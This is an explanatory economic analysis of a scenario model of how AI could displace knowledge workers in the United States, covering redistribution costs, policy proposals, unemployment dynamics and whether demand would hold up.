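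However, much of the capital income wouldn't be available for redistribution. Of the extra $10.9 trillion, about $3.3 trillion a year would replace the additional chips, machines and buildings as they wore out. Another $5.5 trillion would be the return to whoever paid for them. That leaves about $2.1 trillion as a higher return on capital that would have existed anyway. If foreign investors financed all of the additional capital, the American winners would gain $6.1 trillion, and compensating the knowledge workers would take almost two thirds of that.

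The 9 percent figure is also uncertain. It counts the pay lost in knowledge occupations but not what people earn after switching to other work. Including their new pay would reduce the loss to about 6 percent of GDP. But in the model, workers earn the full wage of their new occupation from the first day. In the studies the economists cite, displaced workers who found new jobs lost 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

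Raising the money from capital alone would take about a quarter of all capital income after depreciation, which would lower investors' after-tax return from 8.3 percent to about 6.2 percent. That is less than the 6.5 percent they would earn without AI, so in the model they would have no reason to supply the additional capital. At least part of the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as taxes on consumption or on the higher pay of other workers.

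### Tabarrok's case for optimism

Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, published a more reassuring calculation six days before Anthropic's model came out. He summarized his paper in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). His point is that fast growth can make up for a falling labor share. Starting from 60 percent, the share at which workers as a group break even is

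60 percent / (GDP with AI ÷ GDP without AI)

If AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent a year, GDP after ten years is 34 percent larger than without AI, and the labor share can fall from 60 to 45 percent before workers as a group earn less than they would have without AI. At 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4 percent larger than without AI, so workers break even at a labor share of 45.3 percent (60 / 1.324), which is almost exactly the share in the scenario.

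Tabarrok then works through three views of the next ten years. In a pessimistic one based on Acemoglu's work, growth is 2.1 percent, the labor share falls to 56.6 percent, and keeping workers' total income where it would have been without AI would require a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP. In a more optimistic one, growth is 4.1 percent, the labor share is 51.4 percent, and workers gain without any transfer. In the third, which follows Dario Amodei, AI displaces three quarters of labor income and the labor share falls to 22.9 percent, but growth of 10 percent limits the necessary transfer to 5.3 percent of GDP.

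These transfers protect workers as a group, but Tabarrok acknowledges that individual workers could still lose a great deal. By his measure, Anthropic's extreme scenario requires essentially no transfer, because the gains of builders and nursing aides offset the losses of accountants and programmers. The 9 percent transfer from Korinek and colleagues would make up for the losses in knowledge occupations.

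Tabarrok (2026) responded to that figure in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. Using the explorer's code, he extended the scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required a net transfer to labor. But the model includes no advances in robotics, and assuming none for several more years is optimistic about the workers whose pay rises most.

He also argues that much of the adjustment can happen without anyone retraining. For example, accountants retire, and young people who might have become accountants go into nursing. This is a good argument for a ten-year transition, though he concedes that such adjustment would do little by 2030.

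He proposes shifting taxes from labor to consumption. He assumes that at a labor share of 45 percent, workers do 45 percent of the consuming. Each dollar of tax moved from pay to consumption would then save them 55 cents, and moving taxes worth 5 percent of GDP would save them 2.75 percent of GDP. The shift would raise no extra revenue and would avoid driving away investment, but it is poorly targeted. People in knowledge occupations receive only about 43 percent of all pay in the extreme scenario, so they would get relief worth about 1.2 percent of GDP, and the unemployed would get nothing. Most of the relief would go to workers whose pay had already risen by a third.

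Tabarrok argues that governments can pay on this scale, noting that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020 and that Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery. But the American benefits were an emergency measure and the British payment was a single settlement, while the 9 percent would be due every year for as long as the losses lasted. The British money also went to a wealthy and politically powerful group, not to the people they had enslaved, so it is a precedent for compensating losers who have influence. Knowledge workers may well have that influence, since they include most of the country's lawyers, managers and journalists.

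### Would compensation happen?

Korinek made the main objection himself in a 2017 paper with Joseph Stiglitz, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*. They wrote that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" if they show only that progress can make everybody better off and not how to make that happen. The technical report repeats the warning with the example of import competition from China. Cheaper goods benefited consumers across the United States, while many manufacturing regions lost jobs and got little in return.

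Governments have usually spent little on displaced workers, as the federal program for workers displaced by trade shows. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal for a similar program for workers displaced by AI, which would start with about the same funding, $700 million a year. The transfer in the extreme scenario would be more than 5,000 times as large.

The need for a transfer also depends on who owns the capital, which the model leaves open. If everyone owned an equal part of it, even an unemployed programmer would receive a share of the $10.9 trillion. But according to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the corporate shares held by households. Homes and pension savings are more widely spread, and many knowledge workers have both, so some would recover part of their loss as investors. Younger workers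 and office clerks with few savings would recover very little.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that taxes on labor, governments' usual source of revenue, may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest. In the extreme scenario, revenue from these taxes would stay roughly level in dollars while GDP rose by a third. The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, considers a lasting loss of labor income highly unlikely because it expects displaced workers to move to other jobs, as they have in the past. It therefore advises against changing the tax base in advance. That is reasonable for the modest scenario, but waiting would leave little time to pass new taxes in the extreme one, where most of the change comes after 2027.

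Bill Gates, Andrew Yang and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson are among those who have proposed or defended taxes on robots or computing power, according to a critical review by the Cato Institute (2026). The review adds that President Trump wants AI companies to "give something back to the public". A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that specific taxes on computing would penalize companies for adopting a new technology. People who agree that AI companies should pay something may still be far from agreeing on 9 percent of GDP.

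Others object to compensation as a goal. Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass, quoted by Harvard's Ash Center, criticizes the habit of taxing the winners, sending the losers a check and moving on. People who lose their work also lose status, routine and a sense of purpose, which replacing their income doesn't restore.

### Anthropic's policy proposals

In June 2026, three months before the model, Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States. It groups proposals by how high unemployment rises. Anthropic didn't link them to the model's scenarios, but the unemployment rates suggest this match:

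| Unemployment | Closest scenario | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Modest (3.9) and substantial (4.6) | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, wage insurance, training grants, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for companies that retrain staff |
| About 10 percent | None, though the extreme scenario passes through it | Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, aid for the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
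| Above historical peaks | Extreme (11.9) | Long-term income support, new taxes, and possibly a basic income, public investment funds or shares in AI companies for workers |

Of the proposals, the investment accounts deal most directly with who owns capital. The government already seeds such accounts for children at birth. Anthropic wants to extend them to adults and allow the accounts, which can now hold only index funds, to hold stakes in AI companies. But Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow slowly. At the returns in the extreme scenario, $1,000 invested at the start of 2027 would be worth less than $1,300 three years later.

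If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to control how fast companies displace workers. It insists that these apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others.

Anthropic's proposals are least definite for the highest level of unemployment, when the most money would have to be redistributed. It says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case, but names higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as candidates. It also says it is willing to pay its "fair share", but doesn't name an amount. So far it has committed $350 million, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for a fellowship program for people early in their careers.

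Unemployment is also an unreliable trigger for policies that share the gains. In the substantial scenario, unemployment stays below 5 percent while the labor share falls by four percentage points and capital income rises by 19 percent. The framework does advise governments to watch the labor share and wages as well.

### McCrory at Harvard

Peter McCrory discussed these questions with Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, at a Harvard forum on 23 September 2026. According to a Chinese report on the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* (赵, 2026), McCrory said that if labor's share of income fell, countries that rely on taxing labor would have to consider other taxes, such as those on consumption. He also discussed a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define a token tax as a surcharge on the use of a model,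 applied at the point of sale.

McCrory compared a token tax to taxes on carbon or tobacco and said it could discourage excessive AI adoption. That partly answers the objection that such taxes penalize adoption, because some adoption may be worth discouraging. A company that saves $5 by replacing a $100 worker doesn't pay for that person's months without work. But a tax per token would also apply to a doctor who uses AI to check a diagnosis, and the more the tax discouraged adoption, the less money it would raise for compensation.

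McCrory expected AI to widen inequality among workers because the people who adopt it tend to be better paid, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). In the extreme scenario, however, knowledge workers' pay falls. The outcome depends on whether AI mostly assists well-paid people, as McCrory thinks it does now, or mostly replaces them.

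His team is investigating whether Anthropic can influence that. The idea, which economists call directed technical change, is to steer innovation toward technology that assists workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. Furman asked whether an AI model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement, and McCrory answered that it would augment Furman's work and displace the assistant. An AI company that sells the same model to everyone may have little control over which effect is larger.

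If steering did work, it could raise pay considerably. Suppose AI in the extreme scenario only assisted people and never replaced them, with the same reach, adoption and gain per task. According to the model's equations, leaving out unemployment, the labor share would be about 59 percent. The average wage would be about 19 percent above the no-AI path, compared with about 7 percent under the extreme scenario's automation share. GDP would be about 21 percent higher instead of 43 percent, because companies would need far less new capital.

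## Why so many people would be out of work

In the extreme scenario, AI does 43 percent of all knowledge work by itself, but knowledge employment falls by half that, 21.5 percent. The amount of work AI takes over depends on the technology and on how widely employers use it. Unemployment also depends on how fast pay falls, how easily people can change occupation and how quickly other employers hire them.

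### From an automated task to an unemployed worker

AI automates a task when it does the work without an employee, for example by charting a patient's vitals. The nurse who used to do the charting still has a job. An employer cuts a job when it needs one fewer position. It can do this without dismissing anyone, for example by not replacing a clerk who retires.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. From 2023 to 2025, 7.4 million people were displaced, including 3.3 million who had held their job for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of those 3.3 million had a new job, 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent were neither working nor looking for work, so the unemployment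 rate leaves them out.

Automating 43 percent of knowledge work removes less than 43 percent of knowledge jobs, because a richer economy needs more of the work that people still do. The equations in Korinek and colleagues' technical report can be used to calculate the two effects separately. AI removes about 45 percent of the original demand for knowledge workers, mostly by working alone and to a small extent by helping people work faster. Demand for everything people still do then grows by about 39 percent. If everyone earned the same wage, employers would therefore want about 23 percent fewer knowledge workers than before AI (0.55 × 1.39 ≈ 0.77).

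### Why these people don't simply move

If people could change occupation instantly, that drop would cause no unemployment. About 14 percent of the labor force would move from knowledge work to other occupations, where employers would want 39 percent more people.

Unemployment would also stay low if changing occupation remained hard but pay could fall at once. Employers would keep nearly all their knowledge workers if those workers' wages fell far enough, which in the extreme scenario means 42 percent below what they would have been without AI.

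Mass unemployment therefore requires both slow pay cuts and difficult moves between occupations. The model produces it through the same sequence every month:

1. AI reduces the number of knowledge workers employers want. Compared with the economy before AI, the number they would employ at a common wage is about 4.5 percent lower at the start of 2028, 11 percent lower a year later and 23 percent lower at the start of 2030.
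2. Knowledge workers' pay falls part of the way toward the level at which employers would want all of them. It closes about 6 percent of the gap each month, or half of it in a year.
3. At that pay, employers still have more staff than they want. They stop replacing people who quit, and if that isn't enough they lay people off.
4. The people they lay off look for work in both groups of occupations, but outside knowledge work each of them counts as only 4 percent of a normal applicant.
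5. Employers in other occupations want more staff, and each month they post openings for half of the shortfall.

In normal times, about 0.63 percent of employed knowledge workers become unemployed each month, and employers hire others in their place. Until some time in 2028, employers could make the whole reduction in jobs by replacing fewer of these workers, so the first people affected would be job seekers rather than people with jobs. Wilmers and colleagues found a small-scale version of this at Anthropic, where junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring as the use of AI agents grew.

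By 2029, knowledge employment is falling too fast for companies to rely on resignations alone. It falls by roughly 1 percent a month, so a company with 1,000 knowledge workers would need to cut about ten jobs each month. Three or four workers would quit, fewer than usual because other jobs are hard to find, and the company would lay off the other six or seven. In the model, employers in this position post no openings, so a laid-off knowledge worker can find a job only in another kind of occupation.

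This also means that slow adoption would prevent many layoffs, even if AI became very capable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* that AI would get "really, really good" but spread through the economy more slowly.

### How fast pay falls

The wage rigidity, ξ, is the fraction of the pay gap that remains after a year. The gap is the difference between what knowledge workers earn and the wage at which employers would want to employ all of them. Korinek and colleagues set ξ to 0.5 in all three scenarios. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a value, and the evidence is mixed.

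Employers typically change base pay about once a year and seldom cut it in dollars, so real pay for people who keep their jobs falls mostly through inflation, which could take a decade to close a large gap. That suggests a ξ near 0.9. But pay for new hires moves almost one for one with productivity, and displaced workers often accept less to get back to work. The economists chose a value in between because the shock in their scenarios is large, visible and permanent. Cuts in dollar pay became common in 2009 and 2020, and from 2021 to 2023 real wages fell by several percent within two years because prices rose faster than pay.

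A value of 0.5 is more believable because employers wouldn't have to cut anyone's pay in dollars. With inflation at 2 percent, freezing pay for three and a half years would reduce real pay by slightly more than the 6 percent that employed knowledge workers lose in the extreme scenario.

A study by the investment firm Apollo, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), suggests that pay may adjust even more easily. The researchers compared occupations with heavy AI use to those with little. After 2023, real wage growth fell in the heavy-use occupations, but they detected no effect on employment. The slowdown was concentrated among low earners, with no significant change for the best paid. This is weak evidence about the extreme scenario, because employers who can absorb a small shock by giving smaller raises might not respond the same way to one many times larger.

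### How hard it is to change occupation

If the search discount, μ, were 1, a programmer would have the same chance of becoming an electrician as an unemployed electrician has of finding another job. If it were 0, the switch would be impossible. Anthropic gives three reasons switching is hard: people may not want to change occupation, they may need new skills, and even with those skills it isn't easy to get hired.

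Korinek and colleagues calculated the discount for normal times from official survey data for 2010 to 2019. Among unemployed people who found a job, 19 percent of knowledge workers found one outside knowledge work, and 11 percent of other workers moved into it. Overall, about one in seven people who found a job switched between the two groups.

Those percentages can't be used directly, because they also depend on which group was hiring more. To remove that effect, the economists converted them to odds, 19/81 = 0.23 and 11/89 = 0.12. Faster hiring outside knowledge work raises one of these odds and lowers the other by the same factor, so it cancels out when they are multiplied. What remains is the search discount squared:

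μ = √(0.23 × 0.12) = 0.17

The modest scenario uses a discount of 0.17, the substantial scenario 0.08 and the extreme one 0.04. Nobody can estimate the right discount for workers displaced by AI, because AI hasn't yet displaced enough of them. The economists expect it to be lower than 0.17 for two reasons. First, managers and professionals seldom leave knowledge work. Only 10 percent of those who find a job after unemployment find it outside knowledge work, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers. A discount fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. Second, switching is presumably harder when a large part of the workforce tries it at once, before employers elsewhere have created the jobs.

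The evidence about managers supports the substantial scenario's 0.08 fairly well, but the case for 0.04 is weaker. The model already makes jobs harder to find when many people compete for few openings and delays new openings, so lowering the discount for those reasons partly counts the same obstacles twice. The same method would give sales and office workers, whom AI may displace early, a discount of nearly 0.3. However, the people who switch in normal times are probably those who find it easiest, which is a good reason to expect the average displaced worker to do worse.

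Using a discount of 0.04 instead of the normal 0.17 makes the search for work much longer. In the model, at most 76 percent of normal applicants find a job in a given month, however many openings there are. A laid-off knowledge worker's chance of getting a job in the other group is therefore at most 0.04 × 0.76, or 3 percent a month. At that rate, 69 percent would still be searching after a year. With the normal discount, the limit would be 13 percent a month, and fewer than one in five would still be searching after a year.

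By January 2030, unemployed knowledge workers make up about 10 percent of the labor force, but additional applicants for jobs in other occupations equal only 0.4 percent of it. The country has a severe labor shortage and mass unemployment at the same time.

### How quickly other employers hire

Of these settings, only the speed at which other employers post openings is more favorable in the extreme scenario than in the others. Each month they post openings for half of their shortfall of workers, compared with a quarter in the substantial scenario and a tenth in the modest one. The limit represents their capacity to recruit and train people. For example, a hospital that needs 100 more care assistants may be able to train only 50 at a time.

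Korinek and colleagues describe these speeds as assumptions and cite no data for them. Posting half a month's shortfall is fast for occupations that require a license or an apprenticeship, but a slower speed might not raise unemployment much at first, because with a search discount of 0.04 most of the openings would remain unfilled anyway. Posting speed would matter much more if people could switch easily.

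### Where the displaced workers end up

The explorer page shows how many people leave knowledge work and what happens to them. For the extreme scenario, 葛 (2026), in *程序员转行电工？*, a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, gives the figures from Anthropic's chart:

| Percent of all workers | Mid-2026 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in knowledge work | 62.2 | 59.7 | 48.7 |
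| Moved from knowledge work to another occupation | 0 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Still need to move | 0 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| In other occupations from the start | 37.8 | 37.8 | 37.8 |

In the extreme scenario, 13.5 percent of all workers are displaced from knowledge work, or roughly 22 million people at today's level of employment. By the start of 2030, fewer than two in five of them, or 5.2 percent of all workers, have moved to other work. The remaining 8.3 percent add to normal unemployment, bringing the total to about 12 percent.

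Anthropic calls the whole 13.5 percent "displaced", which is broader than the official definition. The figure is the net decline in knowledge employment, so it includes jobs that employers left unfilled after someone quit.

Knowledge work loses about five times as many workers in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one, but about twelve times as many are still looking for new jobs. In the substantial scenario, most displaced workers find new jobs almost as fast as the old ones disappear. In the extreme scenario, jobs disappear faster and switching is twice as hard, so the number of people still searching builds up.

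### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with other values for wage rigidity and left everything else unchanged. Pay and GDP are in percent above or below the no-AI path:

| Extreme scenario, wage rigidity (ξ) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, knowledge workers, percent | 2.6 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.1 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
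| Knowledge workers' pay | −42.2 | −11.5 | −2.9 | 2.8 |
| Knowledge employment, percent change since mid-2026 | −1.3 | −21.5 | −25.9 | −28.5 |
| GDP | 36.6 | 32.4 | 30.5 | 29.2 |

With the same AI, unemployment among knowledge workers could be anywhere from slightly below normal to 24 percent, so the mass unemployment in the headline depends partly on how fast pay falls. GDP varies much less, because most people still have jobs even at a wage rigidity of 0.9.

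If pay fell at once, nearly all knowledge workers would keep their jobs but earn far less. The pay cut would have to be that large because employers wouldn't need many more people at lower pay.

Knowledge workers as a group would lose more income if wages adjusted at once. Their total pay, calculated as pay times employment, would fall by about 43 percent, compared with 31 percent at a wage rigidity of 0.5 and about 27 percent at 0.9. Slower pay cuts reduce the group's total loss but concentrate it on the people without jobs. A low unemployment rate would therefore be poor evidence that knowledge workers were doing well.

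Neither end of the table is likely. Employers would be unlikely to cut real pay by two fifths in three and a half years, and many people would quit if they tried. At a rigidity of 0.9, a quarter of knowledge workers would be unemployed, while those with jobs would earn about 9 percent more in real terms than in mid-2026. Even very slow adjustment allows real raises because the rigidity applies to the difference between their pay and the average wage, and the average wage keeps rising. But employers with that many applicants would have little reason to give raises. Values around 0.5 fit better with an ordinary pay freeze.

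In the substantial scenario, raising wage rigidity from 0.5 to 0.9 increases unemployment among all workers only slightly, from 4.6 to 5.2 percent. Slow pay cuts can cause mass unemployment only if AI displaces a great many people.

### Could knowledge work grow instead?

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the debate about AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will be able to do many tasks reliably, and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. People can therefore agree with Anthropic about the technology and still reject its unemployment figures. Some economists who reviewed Anthropic's draft questioned whether the occupations AI affects will shrink at all.

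Dario Amodei has described how AI could take over most of a job without putting people out of work. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he said in May 2026, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each person becomes about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). Wilmers and colleagues found a milder version of this at Anthropic, where each sales representative closed more sales and staff processed more contracts as they adopted AI.

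But employment stays steady in Amodei's example only if customers buy ten times as much. That is conceivable for software, because companies have many uses for programs that are too expensive to write today, but much harder to imagine for tax returns or payroll administration. A single company can also grow by winning customers from its competitors, but all companies cannot do this at once.

The model's assumptions rule out growth in knowledge employment. It allows at most one new task for each task AI automates, and it assumes that when a task becomes cheaper, companies increase their use of it by less than the cost falls. This is a weakness in a model meant for comparing different views of AI, because people who expect exposed occupations to grow can't enter that view.

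A stronger response from customers would not save many jobs in the extreme scenario. If the elasticity of substitution were 1 instead of 0.5, the number of knowledge workers employers wanted at a common wage would fall by about 22 percent instead of 23. Customers might buy far more of what AI produces, but 90 percent of AI's work would still involve no employee.

New tasks would make a much larger difference. If one appeared for every two that AI automated, as in recent decades, the fall would be about 10 percent instead of 23. The unemployment figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that no new tasks appear.

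### People who stop looking for work

The model counts people as unemployed until an employer hires them, while the official rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. Of the longer-serving workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 who had no job in January 2026, nearly half had stopped looking.

If the additional jobless people in the extreme scenario behaved the same way, the official unemployment rate would be about 8.5 percent instead of 11.9, with the same number of people employed. This adjustment is rough, because some of the people who left the labor force would have retired anyway and a long search might discourage more people than usual. Still, even the extreme scenario might not produce a record unemployment rate, so the share of adults with a job would be a better guide to job losses.

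Tabarrok relies on retirement and career choices for much of the adjustment, and these could also reduce unemployment. The model leaves out this effect because new workers in it join each group of occupations in proportion to the group's size, even when knowledge employers are laying people off. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, or nearly 9 percent in three and a half years. If no young people replaced the retiring knowledge workers, retirements would account for about two fifths of the decline in knowledge employment.

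That is an upper limit, and the real effect by 2030 would be much smaller. Many of the people who will start work before then have already chosen what to study. Also, most of the decline comes in 2029, when only one year of retirements would help.

### One unemployment rate for very different people

The model treats all knowledge workers as identical, so a 25-year-old call center agent and a 60-year-old lawyer face the same risk of losing their jobs and have the same chance of finding another. Reviewers told Anthropic that the model can give only a very coarse picture of the costs of displacement because it doesn't follow individual workers.

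Older workers who lose their jobs are less likely to find new ones. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 72.9 percent of longer-serving displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had found new jobs by January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 and over. The new job may also pay less. Only about 49 percent of those who went from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier.

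These differences could change how many people are unemployed as well as who they are. Unemployment would be lower than in the scenario if AI mainly replaced office clerks, who leave knowledge work more often, and probably higher if it mainly replaced managers and professionals. In the model, people can also move freely within knowledge work, so an accountant could become a teacher or a nurse without delay. Those moves require training too, which suggests that the model understates unemployment. But if demand for nurses grew while demand for accountants collapsed, some people could retrain without leaving knowledge work.

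The search discount also stays the same however large the pay gap becomes. In the model, workers in other occupations earn about 50 percent more than knowledge workers at the start of 2030. That gap would give knowledge workers a strong reason to retrain and employers short of staff an equally strong reason to pay for the training, which would make switching easier over time. But the gap opens mostly in 2029, too late for many people to qualify as electricians by January 2030.

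### How 11.9 percent compares with the past

The 11.9 percent is the rate at a single moment, the start of 2030, so the monthly rates in the official records are a closer match than annual averages:

| | Unemployment, percent of the labor force |
|---|---|
| Extreme scenario, January 2030 | 11.9 |
| October 2009, peak after the financial crisis | 10.0 |
| December 1982 | 10.8 |
| April 2020 | 14.7 |
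| 1933, annual figure | 24.9 |

Since the Second World War, unemployment has been higher only in April and May 2020. Before that, the postwar record was 10.8 percent, in December 1982, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *April Unemployment Data Show Devastating Effects of the Coronavirus Pandemic*.

Unemployment in the extreme scenario would be higher than in 2009 and would affect different people. In the recession that began in December 2007, as in other recent recessions, job losses fell most heavily on men in construction and manufacturing and on less skilled workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession*. In the scenario, office and professional workers lose their jobs while builders and care workers are in short supply.

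April 2020 was a much faster shock. The economy lost 20.5 million jobs in one month, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported (Beach (2020), in *Statement of William W. Beach*). But most of the unemployed were on temporary layoff and expected to return to the same employer, and the unemployment rate was below 7 percent by the end of the year. In the extreme scenario, the old jobs no longer exist, and unemployment is still rising when the model stops.

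The pandemic also shows how much the official unemployment rate can understate job losses. Many people who lost their jobs in April 2020 weren't counted as unemployed because they didn't look for another, according to WHYY's *Jobless rate spikes to 14.7%, highest since Great Depression*. The share of working-age Americans with a job fell to 51.3 percent, the lowest on record. By some calculations, the true unemployment rate was 23.6 percent, according to PBS's *Jobless rate spikes to 14.7 percent, highest since Great Depression* (2020).

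National unemployment was far worse in the 1930s than in the extreme scenario. It rose from 3.2 percent in 1929 to 24.9 percent in 1933 and stayed above 10 percent until 1940, according to Schmitt's *Unemployment Rates in Hawaii During the 1930's*. These figures are less exact than modern ones. Official monthly data begin only in 1940, and government statisticians estimated the earlier rates afterwards, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force, Employment, and Unemployment, 1929-39*. The rates Schmitt cites also count people on public work relief as unemployed, so they are higher than a count of people with no work at all.

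For knowledge workers alone, the Depression is a closer comparison. Employment outside farming fell by 24.3 percent between 1929 and 1933, and knowledge employment in the extreme scenario falls by 21.5 percent in slightly less time. In the Depression, however, output collapsed along with employment, and no other group of employers was trying to hire. The model's much lower overall unemployment depends on employers outside knowledge work continuing to expand while millions of knowledge workers have lost their pay.

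## Whether demand would hold up, and what else the model leaves out

Employers outside knowledge work can keep hiring only if somebody buys what they produce. The Euronews headline and Anthropic's model both depend on this unstated premise.

Potential output is what an economy could produce with its workers and machines fully employed, while actual output is what it does produce. Aggregate demand is everything that households, companies, governments and foreign customers spend on that output. If demand falls below potential output, companies stop making what they can't sell, and people lose their jobs. That happened in 2009, when American workers and factories could make about as much as two years earlier but customers were spending less.

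The model calculates GDP only from what the available capital and employed workers can produce, and assumes that all of it is sold. Unemployment in the model arises because wages fall slowly and changing jobs is difficult, never because firms lack customers. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore can't produce a loop in which job losses reduce spending and lower spending causes more job losses.

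### Who would buy the extra output?

Most people who live on wages spend nearly all of them, while people who own a lot of capital save much of their income. The marginal propensity to consume is the fraction of an extra dollar of income that someone spends.

In the extreme scenario, workers' total pay is about the same as it would be without AI, so workers as a group could buy about as much. The additional $10.9 trillion a year in income goes to the owners of capital. If they spent 20 cents of each extra dollar, they would buy $2.2 trillion more in goods and services. Somebody else would have to buy the remaining $8.7 trillion worth of output, or companies would have to invest that much more.

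If companies could not sell all they produced, they would cut production, lay off workers and postpone new projects. That would reduce other companies' sales, and those companies would make cuts too. The country would then have mass unemployment without the 15 percent growth.

Unemployment would also be higher than in the published scenario, because employers outside knowledge work would have no reason to expand. In that scenario, 5.2 percent of all workers have moved from knowledge work to other occupations by 2030. If nobody had hired them, the unemployment rate would be about 17 percent instead of 11.9 percent, even if no builders or care workers were laid off.

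### The Citrini scenario

The best-known version of this story is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Citrini Research, a small investment research firm. It too is a "scenario, not a prediction". It appeared in February, seven months before Anthropic's model, and takes the form of a memo written in June 2028. By then, American unemployment is 10.2 percent and labor's share of GDP has dropped to 46 percent, both close to the figures in Anthropic's extreme scenario. But the economy has been in recession since the second quarter of 2027, and share prices are 38 percent below their peak.

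The trouble begins with AI that works very well:

1. Companies use AI agents to replace office workers and expensive software. Profits and share prices rise, and the companies spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. GDP keeps growing for a while, but the income goes to the owners of computing power. The memo calls this "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts without circulating through the rest of the economy.
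3. Displaced office workers take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and competition from people like her lowers other drivers' pay. Professionals who still have jobs start saving more in case they are next.
4. Consumer spending falls, two or three quarters late because well-paid people can live on savings for a time. The top tenth of earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so a 2 percent drop in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent.
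5. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and try to protect their profits by replacing more workers with AI.

Citrini Research argues that falling sales need not slow companies' purchases of AI. In its example, a company that spends $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI switches to $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget quadruples, while its total costs fall by $15 million.

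But that $15 million goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices, and they can spend it. The AI supplier also spends much of its $20 million on chips, electricity and construction. The loop continues only if most of this money goes unspent. The memo has the same problem in its scenario where AI shopping agents push home buyers' commissions from as much as 3 percent to below 1 percent. Real estate agents lose income, but buyers have more money left to spend on other things.

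The third step also conflicts with Anthropic's model, in which pay outside knowledge work rises by a third because so few people manage to switch. The difference depends partly on which jobs people switch to. A former product manager can start driving within days but needs years to become a nurse. Anthropic's model puts drivers and electricians in one group with one wage, so it can't show pay falling in jobs that are easy to enter and rising in the others.

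Investors took the memo seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo, a self-published work of fiction, may have partly caused the stock market's dip that week, which would be the first such case.

### Models in which AI causes a slump

Economists have since worked out the conditions under which such a slump could happen. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, treat AI as an increase in the share of tasks that capital can do. Their slump needs three conditions:

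- Workers spend everything they earn, while capital owners value wealth for its own sake and save more of their income as they get richer.
- Wages in dollars adjust slowly.
- The central bank doesn't lower the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation), or can't.

Workers' spending then exactly covers their own wages, so the income of capital owners has to equal what the owners themselves spend on consumption and investment. At a fixed interest rate, they don't increase that spending. Capital income therefore stays the same, and if it makes up a larger share of the total, the total must be smaller:

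output after AI / output before AI = capital share before / capital share after

In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, the capital share rises from 40 to 43 percent. Output falls by 7 percent (40/43 = 0.93), although the same technology could have raised it by 10 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the capital share rises from 40 to 54.8 percent, and the same calculation gives a 27 percent fall in output. No central bank would leave interest rates alone through such a collapse, so the 27 percent is a measure of how much spending somebody would have to replace.

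Demand can fall even if no company makes a mistake. Each company cuts its costs by automating, but together they reduce the wages that pay for everyone's products. Sales can then fall even at the companies that automate.

The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

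In his formal version, people buy a baseline amount whatever their income, plus a fraction of what they earn:

GDP = baseline consumption / (1 − average marginal propensity to consume)

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. When workers receive 60 percent of income, the average share spent is 0.62, and with baseline consumption of 38, GDP is 38 / 0.38 = 100. AI then cuts the labor share to 5 percent, which lowers the average to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. GDP drops to 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

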